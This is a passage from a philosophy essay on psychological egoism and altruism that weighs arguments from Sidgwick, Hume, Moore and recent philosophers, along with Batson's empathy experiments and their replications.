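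Sidgwick thought that the same thing happens with more serious pursuits. A man who finds his life dull takes up some scientific or socially useful work just to be occupied. He finds it irksome at first, but after a while he wants the work to succeed. (Sidgwick adds that people who keep their minds on their own enjoyment during such pursuits enjoy them less, a point that matters later for whether seeking happiness is selfish.)

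He found kindness a harder case, since we share the pleasures and pains of people we love, and affection is itself pleasant. He was persuaded because our feelings often don't match our impulses to help. A true story of suffering can be gripping, even enjoyable in the way a tragedy is, and still make us want to help at some cost to ourselves. When the story does hurt, the easiest way to stop the pain is often to think about something else. Sidgwick says we sometimes notice an impulse to do that, and can tell it apart from the impulse to help. Lincoln, too, could have waited to forget the piglets instead of going back for them.

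Sidgwick also argues, following Francis Hutcheson, that we may cultivate kind feelings for the pleasure they bring, much as a gourmand cultivates his appetite. But if we succeed, we end up desiring the other person's good.

An egoist will answer that people help to avoid the guilt they would feel if they looked away. Sidgwick could only consult his own feelings on that point.

### Aims that nobody notices

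Sidgwick expected hedonists to reply that people aim at pleasure unconsciously. He admitted that this is hard to disprove, but said that it is just as hard to prove. Every act has many consequences. Eating, for example, brings pleasure, a full stomach and another day of life. If we ignore what the eater consciously wants, we need another way to decide which consequence was the aim, and Sidgwick saw no clear one.

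He also says that human action, considered apart from consciousness, is just the movement of a living body, and that if such movements have an end, it is more likely to be the survival of the organism or its species than pleasure. Hedonists get the idea of pleasure from introspection and the idea of an unnoticed aim from outside observation, and he thinks neither source supports the idea of an unnoticed aim at pleasure. He also finds no evidence that all our impulses in childhood were for pleasure. Children seem to him, if anything, less calculating than adults.

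Sidgwick was wrong to suppose that only bodily ends are left once we set consciousness aside. Psychologists now think that introspection can't reach many of our motives, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and an unconscious motive can have a definite object, such as other people's approval. But he was right to ask for a method, and his gourmand illustrates the one that can also test egoistic explanations of helping, which is to look for cases where two desires that usually go together lead to different behaviour.

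### Who has to prove what

Without such evidence, it matters which side has the burden of proof. Hume, in *Of Self-love*, puts it on the egoist. He says the "obvious appearance of things" is that people feel friendship, compassion and gratitude, and that we should accept this until someone shows that these feelings are really forms of self-interest.

Hume admits that in physics the true cause of something may be the least obvious one, but he thinks the passions are different, because subtle reasoning has very little power to produce them. If a man grieves for a friend who was his patron, self-interest may well be part of the reason, and out of vanity he may hide this from himself. But if the friend depended on *him*, the egoist has to come up with some obscure benefit that the man has lost. Hume says that people do hide motives from themselves, but never because the motives are too intricate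 to notice. He compares the egoist's account to explaining the movement of a loaded wagon by tiny wheels and springs like those of a watch. He adds that animals are kind to one another and to us, and that nobody suspects them of refined calculation.

This argument works better against egoists who invent elaborate calculations than against one who offers the simple explanation that the man is grieving because he misses his friend's company. Sober and Wilson argue that we shouldn't take common sense at face value on a question of fact. Introspection doesn't settle the question either. Hutcheson's "honest farmer" says he loves his children with no thought of his own good, but some people look inward and report only self-interested motives.

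Hume's most moving example is a mother who ruins her health nursing her sick child, then dies of grief when the child dies. He asks what interest of her own she could have been pursuing. An egoist can reasonably answer that her grief shows how much her happiness depended on the child's recovery, so nursing the child was her best chance of being happy.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

The egoist may also point out that a mother like Hume's wants to save her child herself, rather than have just anyone do it. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, calls a desire relational if it is about both oneself and someone else. Sober and Wilson had classed such desires as neither egoistic nor altruistic. May argues that some of them are plainly egoistic or plainly altruistic.

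In one of May's examples, Milhouse wants to steal an enjoyable kiss from Lisa and doesn't care how she feels about it. In another, Nate sees a car flip over, trapping a young woman called Brenda. Other people there could help, but Nate wants to be the one who saves her, and not as a means to anything else. Both desires are about two people, but May distinguishes them by whose benefit each one requires. Milhouse gets what he wants only if he enjoys the kiss, while Nate gets what he wants only if Brenda is better off.

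When someone's benefit is part of what one wants in this way, May calls that person an "essential beneficiary" of the desire. An ultimate desire is egoistic if its only essential beneficiary is the person who has it, and altruistic if its essential beneficiaries include someone else. So Milhouse's desire is egoistic and Nate's is altruistic. May's hardest case is Liz, who wants a game of tennis that she and her friend Tracy will both enjoy. May is inclined to call her desire altruistic, but to refute egoism he needs only the weaker claim that it is not egoistic. If she ultimately wants Tracy to enjoy the game, even as part of wanting them both to enjoy it, egoism is false.

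If a passer-by had reached Brenda first, Nate might have been a little disappointed. We would expect this whether he was after the glow of having helped or ultimately wanted to save her himself, so his disappointment would not be evidence for one motive over the other.

May's test for altruism is broad, though. A man might collect rescues as other people collect stamps, and be sorry when a month goes by without an accident. He can't rescue people without benefiting them, so if he ultimately wants to rescue them, his desire is altruistic by this test. Most people would hesitate to call it that, but he would still be a counterexample to egoism, since his own benefit isn't part of what he wants. If he ultimately wants the pride he takes in his collection, egoism can easily explain his behavior.

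### After one's own death

People sometimes want things to happen that they won't be there to benefit from. Hume observes that we want our friends to do well even when absence or death will keep us from sharing in it. Parents make wills and pay for life insurance for similar reasons. If a father with a week to live signs his house over to his daughter, he won't be there to see her enjoy it, so it is hard to see what happiness he expects to get from her living there.

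The egoist answers that the dying man gets peace of mind in his last week. A believer may also hope for a reward in heaven. Even a madman who provides in his will for a chimpanzees' tea party can enjoy imagining it beforehand.

This answer assumes that the father wants the peace of mind and wants his daughter to have the house only as a means to it. To separate the two, imagine that he must choose between two documents and then take a drug that makes him forget which one he signed. If he signs the first, his daughter gets the house, but he spends his last week convinced that she got nothing. If he signs the second, she gets nothing, but he spends the week convinced that she has the house. A hedonist who thinks that people always choose what they expect to make them happiest has to predict that he will leave her with nothing. Many fathers would say that they would give her the house and put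 up with the bad week. But nobody has run the experiment, and fathers may overestimate how selfless they would be.

The egoist might say that the father couldn't bear to sign his daughter's house away. But he would feel the horror of signing for only a minute and then have peace of mind for a week, so by the hedonist's own standard he should sign.

The egoist could also change what counts as the father's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theories identify a person's self-interest with the satisfaction of her desires, although the more plausible versions restrict which desires count. Without a restriction, the daughter's having the house is good for her father simply because he wants it, even when he is dead. But this makes him an egoist in name only, because he still wants his daughter to have the house for its own sake, as the altruist says, and the theory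 only adds that this is good for him.

The egoist's best reply may be to appeal to the father's present feelings instead of those he expects to have next week. Perhaps he leaves his daughter the house because the thought of her living there pleases him and the thought of her homeless pains him. That may be true of everyone who makes a will. But then pleasure is the cause of his desire and not its aim, which is for his daughter to have the house.

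## Pleasure as a cause of desire rather than its aim

The dying father already has the pleasure of picturing his daughter in the house. In *Principia Ethica*, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) thought that people become psychological hedonists mainly because they confuse this kind of pleasure with the kind they hope to get. His example is a glass of port.

Suppose I think about drinking a glass of port that I don't have. The idea gives me a feeling of pleasure, which helps to produce the beginnings of action that we call desire. Moore is ready to admit that a pleasure like this helps cause every desire. But I want the port, not the pleasure of thinking about it, which I already have. The hedonist claims that I want the pleasure I expect to get from *drinking* the port. Moore and the hedonist could both say that I want the port because of pleasure, and Moore blames this shared wording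 for the confusion. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, between "a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure".

Moore also tried to show that the hedonist is wrong about the port. If my desire were for pleasure alone, he says, it might lead me to drink wormwood, since nothing in the desire would direct me to wine. This argument is weaker, because it shows only that I must have wine in mind as well as pleasure. The hedonist can agree, since he thinks I want the port as a means to pleasure. Like Feinberg's regress, the argument works only against someone who thinks people want nothing but pleasure, even as a means.

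Still, Moore had found an alternative to hedonism that keeps its appeal. Pleasure might play a part in everything we want without being the only thing we ultimately want. He said he could not vouch for the psychology, but several recent philosophers have tried to work it out.

### What people want and what keeps them wanting it

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, points out that Bentham's claim that pain and pleasure are our two "sovereign masters" is ambiguous. They might govern us by being what our desires are about, or by determining which desires we keep.

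*Inferential hedonism* is what philosophers usually mean by psychological hedonism, the view that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe getting them will bring pleasure. *Reinforcement hedonism* is the view that people can have ultimate desires for anything, including another person's good, but that these desires last only if they are in fact connected with pleasure.

The pleasure can come from getting what we want or from just imagining it. Garson needs to include imagining because people can want things all their lives without getting them. In his example, a monk may go on wanting sex for decades because he enjoys the thought of it.

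Ruth, for example, wants her son Sam to be happy at school. According to the inferential hedonist, she ultimately wants to feel good, and she wants Sam to be happy because she believes that she will feel good if he is. According to the reinforcement hedonist, she may want Sam's happiness for its own sake. On this view, her delight when he comes home cheerful and her pleasure in picturing him with friends sustain this desire, whether or not she notices.

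The two theories make different predictions if Ruth's beliefs about her pleasure are wrong. Suppose a doctor mistakenly tells her that an illness will soon leave her unable to feel anything about Sam's happiness. Or suppose she has the illness but doesn't know it.

| | Inferential hedonism | Reinforcement hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth wrongly believes that Sam's happiness will stop affecting her feelings | She stops wanting him to be happy | She goes on wanting it |
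| Sam's happiness has stopped affecting her feelings, but she hasn't noticed | She goes on wanting it until she notices | She gradually stops wanting it |

Most parents who got the false diagnosis would probably start worrying about who would look after their child. That counts against inferential hedonism, but it doesn't show that reinforcement hedonism is true, because someone who thinks Ruth's love has nothing to do with pleasure would expect the same reaction.

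Garson's evidence for reinforcement hedonism comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous a few hours later. The rat had acquired an aversion to sugar water but didn't know it, so it went after the sugar water as before. As soon as the rat tasted it again, it felt sick and quickly lost interest. Dickinson's explanation is that animals capable of forming goals can form harmful ones, and that pleasure and pain evolved to bring those goals back into line with the body's needs. Feeling sick changed what the rat wanted, but this doesn't mean the rat had been pursuing a pleasant feeling all along.

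An inferential hedonist could say instead that the rat wanted a pleasant feeling and learned that sugar water no longer provided one. Garson concedes this, but he prefers his own explanation because he thinks there are independent reasons to reject inferential hedonism. The experiment therefore supports his theory only for someone who already accepts those reasons.

He also concedes that he has no argument that pleasure is the *only* thing that sustains ultimate desires. Other mechanisms might too, and he treats this as a question for experiment. This is a large concession, because without "only," reinforcement hedonism is just the familiar idea that we tend to lose interest in things that make us miserable.

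### Choosing by how it feels to imagine

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, gives pleasure an even larger role. In *Human Motives* (2024), he uses the science of emotion and decision-making to build the strongest form of psychological hedonism he can, and then tries to refute it. He had already set out most of this science in *On Valence* (2023). The science suggests that people choose roughly as follows. Anna, for example, could go to the concert or sit with her friend.

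1. Anna imagines each option and what would come of it.
2. The brain systems that would evaluate the real events evaluate the imagined ones, and she feels some pleasure or displeasure now.
3. That feeling becomes part of how she imagines the option, so that the concert seems appealing and the bus ride to her friend's house seems tedious.
4. She combines these feelings with how likely each outcome is and how much effort it would take. Unless the result conflicts with a goal she already has, she generally picks the option that feels best overall.

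In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) identifies desires with the states in step 3. On his view, to want something is to imagine it with pleasure built into the image. His book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), which this essay introduces, distinguishes these felt desires from the intention Anna ends up with, which can later conflict with them.

Pleasure and displeasure let people in this process compare things that have nothing else in common. Someone deciding whether to rob a beehive has to weigh the taste of honey against the pain of the stings. Anna has to weigh music against keeping a sick friend company.

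Carruthers accepts the four steps but thinks that whether they rule out altruism depends on what pleasure is. They seem to rule it out because, if Anna chooses whichever option feels better, her aim appears to be the feeling.

Suppose that pleasure is a good quality that some experiences have, as many philosophers believe. Then Anna can be attracted to the visit only because she expects good experiences from it, and the pleasure she feels when she imagines it is a sample of them. She is choosing between experiences of her own, and she will visit her friend only if she expects that to feel better than the alternatives. This view is psychological hedonism, which is a form of egoism.

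Carruthers thinks instead that pleasure is a *representation of value*, something like a perception. The pleasure of tasting a ripe strawberry represents the strawberry as good, much as seeing it represents it as red. When Anna imagines her friend cheering up and feels pleased, her friend's cheering up strikes her as good. Although she is the one who feels the pleasure, it is about her friend. Similarly, I need some experience of a bus to dodge it, but I am trying to avoid the bus rather than my experience of it.

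The difference matters most if Anna knows that the concert would make her happier than the visit. If she is choosing between experiences, she will go to the concert. If she is responding to how good each outcome seems, she can still find the thought of her friend sitting alone worse than the thought of missing the music. She then visits her friend because doing so strikes her as valuable in itself, not because she thinks it will make her feel good, as Carruthers says of someone who saves a life.

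The same account also allows for acting from duty. Carruthers reports that people's beliefs about a thing change how it feels to them, so a wine tastes better to someone who expects it to be good. Likewise, Anna's belief that she owes her friend a visit could make staying away feel worse when she imagines it. Breaking an obligation would then be what seems bad to her, rather than her own suffering or her friend's.

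### Is pleasure about the world?

The argument now depends on whether Carruthers is right about pleasure. The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend a rival theory on which pleasure is a kind of command, "more of this!", and displeasure is "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself. If every decision depends on such commands, people always choose in order to have or avoid certain experiences, and Carruthers agrees that hedonism would then follow.

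He has several objections to the rival theory. One is that commands to act ought to show up in the parts of the brain that plan actions, but pleasure and displeasure mostly show up elsewhere. Another is that people stare at gruesome accidents. If their horror were a command to have less of it, they should look away at once. But if it represents the accident as bad, it makes sense that it holds their attention, because bad things are important to know about. This second objection is suggestive but not decisive, since Barlassina and Hayward could reply that horrified onlookers are also curious, and that their curiosity is stronger.

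Carruthers's most useful point is that when we imagine something, we react to the thing itself rather than to our experience of it. A hiker who imagines a bear coming towards her is frightened of the bear, not of the experience of seeing one. Imagining a scene sets off the same responses as meeting it, so her displeasure at the imagined scene should also be about the bear. Psychologists who study how people imagine the future often write as if we were predicting our own feelings. Carruthers replies that this is a hedonist interpretation of their findings, which fit equally well with the view that people are estimating how good things are. That seems right, but then the findings don't support him against the hedonist either.

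The value that he thinks pleasure represents is also odd. On his theory, pleasures can be correct or mistaken, as perceptions can, so there has to be something in nature for them to be correct about. He says this is *adaptive* value, which is roughly what helps a creature and its relatives survive and reproduce. A critic might say that this makes Anna's pleasure at the thought of helping her friend selfish after all, because it is about her genes.

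Carruthers can reply that Anna doesn't think of it that way. Pleasure represents things to her simply as better or worse, and she need never have heard of genes. Passing on one's genes is also different from one's own good, since raising many children can exhaust a parent. But suppose Anna is pleased at the thought of helping a stranger, and helping him would do nothing for her genes or her relatives'. Carruthers's theory then has the awkward consequence that her pleasure seems to misrepresent the value of helping him. Her motive would still be altruistic, but it would depend on something like an illusion.

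### Desire as pleasure in what we imagine

Many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, so that to enjoy an experience is to want it to continue. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing a tedious job but rarely want the finishing to continue. He thinks we should explain desire in terms of pleasure instead, as does Smithies in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. On Smithies's theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine it not happening. Stronger desires dispose you to feel greater pleasure.

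Moore thinks the pleasant thought of port causes a desire for port, whereas Smithies thinks being pleased by the thought is the same thing as wanting the port. On Smithies's view, nobody could have the desire without being disposed to feel the pleasure.

Smithies's example is Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who loves Demetrius although he doesn't love her. She isn't pleased that he loves her, because she knows he doesn't, but when she imagines that he does, what she imagines pleases her. Smithies thinks this is why unrequited love is bittersweet. She has to enjoy what she imagines, not just the act of imagining it. If some quirk of my nerves made my toes tingle pleasantly whenever I imagined rain, it wouldn't follow that I wanted rain.

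One attraction of the theory is that it explains how we know what we want. I usually have to ask you or watch what you do to find out whether you want another glass of wine, but I can find out whether I want one by thinking of it and noticing how I feel.

The theory may sound like psychological hedonism, and the philosopher Michael Smith has objected that it is. Smithies answers that parents can take pleasure in looking after their children without doing it *for* the pleasure. Their pleasure determines that they have the desire to do it, but the object of that desire is still the children's welfare.

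A harder objection is that people enjoy imagining things they don't seem to want. Somebody with a job and a family may love to daydream about living alone in the woods. Smithies says that this person does want to live there, a little, but wants other things much more. That is plausible in this case, but it can't be the whole answer. A review of another philosopher's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions people who enjoy daydreaming about things they would never bring about, even for a good bribe. Smithies could say that some of them enjoy the daydream and not what happens in it, as people enjoy horror films. But then we need a way to tell whether someone enjoys the daydream or the events in it, and it shouldn't depend on whether they want those events to happen.

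It is also unclear whether people always feel pleasure at the thought of what they set out to do. Fred Feldman, another philosopher, describes a man who does his duty for its own sake and honestly says that he gets no pleasure from it. If even the thought of doing his duty gives him no pleasure, Smithies concludes that he has no desire to do it and does it only because he believes it is right. This would be a problem for the whole debate about egoism, which is about people's ultimate *desires*. If some actions don't come from desires, people could act unselfishly even if every ultimate desire were for their own good.

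### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge challenged all these theories by showing that he could separate a rat's motivation from its pleasure by changing its level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When he raised it, rats ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more than usual when they ate it. They would even eat food that seemed to disgust them. When he lowered it, rats lost interest in food and could starve unless someone fed them, but they still showed the usual signs of enjoying sugar once it was in their mouths.

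Berridge describes this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". He thinks something similar happens in addiction, where repeated use of a drug makes the brain increasingly responsive to it, and the addict still craves the drug long after the pleasure has faded.

An addict's desire seems to outlast the pleasure that should have sustained it, which is awkward for reinforcement hedonism. Garson replies that nobody has yet documented a person who strongly wants something but expects no pleasure from it. As Garson admits, this protects inferential hedonism from a decisive refutation. It does less for his own theory, on which the addict's expectations shouldn't matter. He can say that the addict still enjoys imagining the drug, which may be true, but the craving could also have a different cause.

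Carruthers can accept the results more easily. On his account, the brain's evaluation of a thing separately produces a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and an urge to act. Dopamine could strengthen the rat's urge without changing the feeling. But he must then accept that pleasure governs only what an animal does by weighing up its options, rather than everything it does.

Smithies says that the rats with raised dopamine are driven to eat the food but probably don't *want* it, because the prospect gives them no pleasure. He compares them to an imaginary man who turns on every radio he sees, without caring about music or news or seeing any point in it. The comparison is good, but if Smithies says the same about every creature that pursues something without taking pleasure in the prospect, no experiment of this kind could count against his view. "We take pleasure in the thought of everything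 we want" would then be a claim about how to use the word "want".

### Does a selfish origin make a desire selfish?

If pleasure or reward does shape what we want, someone may still feel that concern for others is not quite genuine when we acquired it by being rewarded for it. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, try to accommodate this feeling by classifying motives for helping according to what produced the desire as well as what the desire is for.

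A mechanism that produces desires is egoistic, in their sense, if it evolved only because it helped its owner to reproduce. It is altruistic if it evolved at least partly because it helped others to reproduce. (This is a biological distinction, and has nothing to do with anybody's intentions.) They count learning from rewards as egoistic, because even solitary animals as simple as sea slugs can do it. The main types of motive are then:

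| What the desire is for | Altruistic origin | Egoistic origin |
|---|---|---|
| Another's good | Classical altruism | Nonclassical altruism |
| Neither one's own good nor another's | Impersonal agency | Impersonal agency |
| One's own good | Egoism | Egoism |

Parents born with a disposition to help their children in need are classical altruists. Piccinini and Schulz's best example of nonclassical altruism comes from military training. Rewards, punishments and shared hardship lead soldiers to care about their comrades and want them to do well, much as family members do. Someone who enlists for the adventure may also protect his community, but he is an impersonal agent.

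Piccinini and Schulz call the soldiers altruists, but they think the gap between altruism and egoism is narrower than philosophers have supposed and probably matters less morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to a "taint" of egoism in desires like the soldiers'.

The bottom row of the table gives a reason to doubt that there is any taint, since it reads "egoism" all the way across. Suppose people evolved a tendency to store food because it kept their relatives alive, and this tendency makes one man want to hoard food for himself. Nobody would think him less greedy on learning how the tendency evolved. If an altruistic origin doesn't make a desire for one's own good less egoistic, it is hard to see why an egoistic origin should make a desire for another person's good less altruistic.

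Talking about where a desire came from also makes it easy to confuse what the desire is useful for with what the person wants. *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2022), a companion paper, describes nonclassical altruists as having ultimate desires to help others "for the sake of the organism providing the help". But if the soldier's desire is ultimate, he wants his comrade to live for its own sake, whatever he gained by learning to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds to the confusion by counting desires that a person derives from a desire for her own well-being as nonclassical altruism. On that definition, Lincoln would be a nonclassical altruist even if the egoist were right that he rescued the piglets only for his peace of mind, and the egoist and the altruist would have nothing left to disagree about.

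A desire that still depends on pleasure is a harder case than one that merely began with it. Garson thinks reinforcement hedonism deserves the name "hedonism" because, if it is true, our concern for other people would disappear once its connection with pleasure was broken. A woman might look after her father, who has dementia, and find some happiness in it for two years. If the happiness then stopped, and some months later she no longer much cared what became of him, it would be natural to conclude that she had only been looking after him for herself.

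But suppose that during the two good years somebody had offered her a more enjoyable way to spend her afternoons, which would have left her father alone and frightened. If her own pleasure had been all she ultimately wanted, she would have accepted. If she ultimately wanted him to be looked after, she could have refused, even though this desire depended on the happiness that looking after him brought her. Going without sleep for long enough might also have worn away her concern, but that wouldn't mean she was looking after him for the sake of sleep. While it lasted, her concern was for him, though he would have had good reason to wish it were more durable.

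## Experiments on why people help

Psychologists won't offer a dying father a drug to make him forget which document he signed, but they can run milder experiments of the same kind, in which a person can get whatever the egoist thinks she wants without helping anyone. If she helps anyway, she probably wanted something else. C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas ran the most influential of these experiments.

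Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, use a story about an office to explain how they infer motives. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert, because she would be nice to him in either case. After lunch Suzie finds two concert tickets from her father in her mail, walks coolly past Frank and invites John. Frank concludes that she was after the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without him.

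Batson's idea was to separate people's possible goals on purpose, for many people at once, and count what they did.

### Shocks for Elaine

Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathic concern produces an ultimate desire for the other person's good. Empathic concern is a feeling for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. It differs from personal distress, in which we are upset or alarmed ourselves, and from feeling what the other person feels. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson points out that we can feel concern for an unconscious accident victim.

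Experimenters usually vary participants' concern for a person in need by telling some to imagine how the person feels and others to stay objective, or by making the person seem more or less like them.

*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (Miyazono and Inarimori, 2021) describes an early experiment in which participants swallowed a capsule and then heard a fictional news report about Katie Banks, who was struggling after her parents' deaths. The capsule was a placebo, but the experimenters told some participants that it would relax them and others that it would arouse them. Participants who imagined Katie's feelings and believed the capsule was relaxing were the most likely to offer her help. Those who imagined her feelings but expected arousal were less likely to help, probably because they attributed their emotion to the capsule. So the emotion seems to matter, not just the effort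 of imagining.

An egoist can accept all of this and still argue that people may help to get rid of an unpleasant feeling of concern. Batson and his colleagues tested that explanation in an experiment published in 1981.

Forty-four women studying introductory psychology took part. Each watched what she took to be a live television picture of another student, Elaine, trying to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The picture was actually a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. Elaine was clearly uncomfortable, and after the second trial she told the assistant that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the observer whether she would.

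The experimenters gave each woman a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the women, the answers closely resembled their own, which was meant to raise their concern for Elaine. For the other half, the answers were very different. The experimenters also varied how easily the women could escape the sight of Elaine's suffering. They told some that if they refused to take her place they could leave, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials.

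There were eleven women in each of the four groups. The table gives the number who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Elaine seemed different (low concern) | Elaine seemed similar (high concern) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 2 of 11 (18%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Had to keep watching | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can simply leave. The women who thought Elaine was different from them did help less in that case. Those who thought she was similar helped about as often whether or not they could leave, as we would expect if they wanted her suffering to stop.

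Each group had eleven women, so one woman's decision changed her group's helping rate by about nine percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in helping among the concerned women. However, Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments that used another kind of need and another way of making escape easy or difficult.

The pattern did not hold in a 1983 experiment in which Batson and his colleagues told participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported considerable concern behaved as the egoist predicts. The researchers had expected this, since they hypothesized that concern produces an altruistic desire, not that this desire is stronger than the fear of pain. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever concerned people fail to help, its defenders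 can say that some other desire was stronger. The result also fits Kavka's predominant egoism, which allows that people are unselfish mostly when it requires little sacrifice.

### Escaping the thought of her

An egoist might say that the concerned women expected thoughts of Elaine to trouble them all evening if they left, and took the shocks to prevent this. Lincoln gave this kind of reason for going back to the pigs. If the women did expect this distress, leaving was no real escape, and the egoist and the altruist make the same prediction about the right-hand column of the table.

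According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape psychologically, by putting the person in need out of their minds. Empathic concern went with more helping even among people who thought this would be easy. This comes close to asking whether Lincoln would still have gone back for the piglets if he had known he would soon forget them.

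The result applies to strangers in a laboratory, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few people would believe that they could leave their own mother in grave distress and not be troubled afterwards. So the explanation that Stocks's team ruled out for strangers could still explain why we help parents, children and close friends. This is frustrating, because these are the people most of us are surest we genuinely care about.

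### A friend for Janet

Another egoistic explanation is that people help because they fear what others will think of them if they don't. The egoist can explain why concern increases helping by adding that people expect more blame for ignoring someone who arouses sympathy.

Jim Fultz, Batson and their colleagues tested this in 1986. They told students they were taking part in a study of how people form impressions of one another, and gave them notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from out of state who was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. They asked some students to imagine how Janet felt, and others to be as objective as possible and concentrate on her techniques for getting her message across. Afterwards they unexpectedly invited the students to join a study of long-term relationships, which would mean meeting Janet and trying to become her friend, and let them say how much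 time they would spend with her over the next month.

The experimenters made the decision private for some students. These students believed that nobody else would read Janet's notes, returned their answers in sealed envelopes, and knew that if they said no, Janet would never find out that anyone had asked them. The other students knew that the experimenter would read the notes and see their answers, and that Janet would hear if they turned her down.

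The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, in private as well as in public. If they had offered more because they feared disapproval, the difference should have disappeared in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that this experiment and a similar one make altruism look like a much more plausible explanation than fear of disapproval.

This conclusion now looks less secure. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, registered their plan and then repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates. They included men, who read a note from "Mark", and let students offer anything from zero to ten hours. Neither asking students to imagine the writer's feelings nor letting them decide in private significantly changed how much time they offered. But students who reported more empathic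 concern did offer more time, and this link was about as strong in private as in public.

McCauley and colleagues call this a "partially successful replication". In an earlier draft, *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation*, they were more pessimistic, writing that the results "sit uneasily" with the evidence from 1986.

The part of the replication that succeeded can't support the original conclusion, because it is only a correlation. The 1986 experimenters randomly chose which students would imagine Janet's feelings, so if those students offered more time, the instruction was probably the reason. But the level of concern that students reported in the replication was not randomly assigned. A lonely student might feel for Janet because he knows what loneliness is like, and offer her ten hours because he would like a friend himself. His concern and his offer would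 then be correlated even if he ultimately desired only his own happiness. A student who thinks people ought to help might also feel more concern and offer more time, without the concern having caused the offer.

The part that failed doesn't refute Batson either. The instruction to imagine the writer's feelings raised students' reported concern by only about a third of a point, on a scale where they averaged just under five. Students who reported one more point of concern offered about half an hour more of their time. Even if concern caused that whole difference, the instruction should have added only about ten minutes to the average offer. Offers could range from nothing to ten hours, so 280 students were far too few to detect that. But if the instruction is that weak, Fultz's team may have been lucky to find a clear effect with far fewer students.

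### Can experimenters make people more generous?

Batson's argument works only if experimenters can change how much people help by changing how concerned they are. Evidence that concern and helping go together is easy to find. William McAuliffe and his colleagues found strong support for the link in a preregistered online study of 680 participants in 2018. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites this study in response to worries about the small samples in older experiments.

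There is weaker evidence that asking people to imagine someone's feelings makes them help more. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) pooled the results of many experiments that used such instructions. Compared with giving no instructions, telling people to stay objective reduced their concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings didn't significantly increase it. Most people apparently sympathise unless someone tells them not to. The "high concern" groups in these experiments may therefore have felt about as much concern as people normally do, while the groups they were compared with were trying to be detached.

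Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, tested whether empathy makes people more generous with real money. Each of 474 participants in Cologne chose whether to split ten euros equally with an unknown person in the same session or keep eight and give two. Beforehand, about half of them spent five minutes writing about how the other person might feel and how the decision would affect that person, while the rest wrote about yesterday's weather. Writing about the other person raised reported empathy from 2.2 to 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. In that group, 37% split the money equally, compared with 31% of those who wrote about the weather, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

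The sample was big enough to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology, so if empathy made people more generous here, the effect was small. But the recipient was another person who had come to the laboratory that day, with no particular need of five euros. Batson's hypothesis is about concern for people in need, so this is not a strong test of it.

*Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (Klimecki, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) reports a very different result when the recipients did need help. Its 50 participants watched 44 short videos and decided after each one what share of a sum of money to give to the people in it. They gave an average of 71% after videos of people suffering, such as a helpless child in an orphanage, and 31% after videos of people doing everyday things. They gave 43% to an unknown person when there was no video.

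This is a large effect, but the design doesn't show that empathy caused it. Every participant saw both kinds of video and could have guessed what the experimenters expected. A child in an orphanage also needs money more than two people having a chat do, so someone who felt nothing but thought that money should go where people need it most would have divided it the same way.

More recent experiments give little support to the idea that inducing empathy changes behaviour. In *Empathy and Prosocial Learning*, 1,188 participants in three experiments had to learn to make choices that would benefit real people in need. Neither raising empathy nor letting others see the results affected how well they learned. People who felt more concern did learn slightly better, but the relationship was weak. Learning is a different kind of effort from volunteering, so we can infer little from this about the sealed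 envelopes. Still, as in the replication with Janet, concern predicted what people did, but the experimenters' attempts to produce it made no difference.

### Do we help because we see ourselves in others?

Even if concern does lead people to help, an egoist can argue that feeling for someone blurs the boundary between ourselves and that person, so that in helping her we help ourselves. Eighteenth-century egoists claimed that parents love their own likeness in their children, and some modern psychologists have a more careful version of the idea. This objection is especially serious for the Elaine experiment, because the experimenters made Elaine seem similar to the women taking part, which raised their concern for her.

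In 1997 Cialdini, Brown and colleagues tried to measure this merging in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. They asked 90 students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, and to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students then said how much they would help, with options ranging from doing nothing, through handing over an apartment guide, to letting the person move in rent-free. They also rated their empathic concern and their "oneness" with the person. To measure oneness, the researchers asked which of seven increasingly overlapping pairs of circles best represented the relationship, and how far the students would use the word "we" to describe it.

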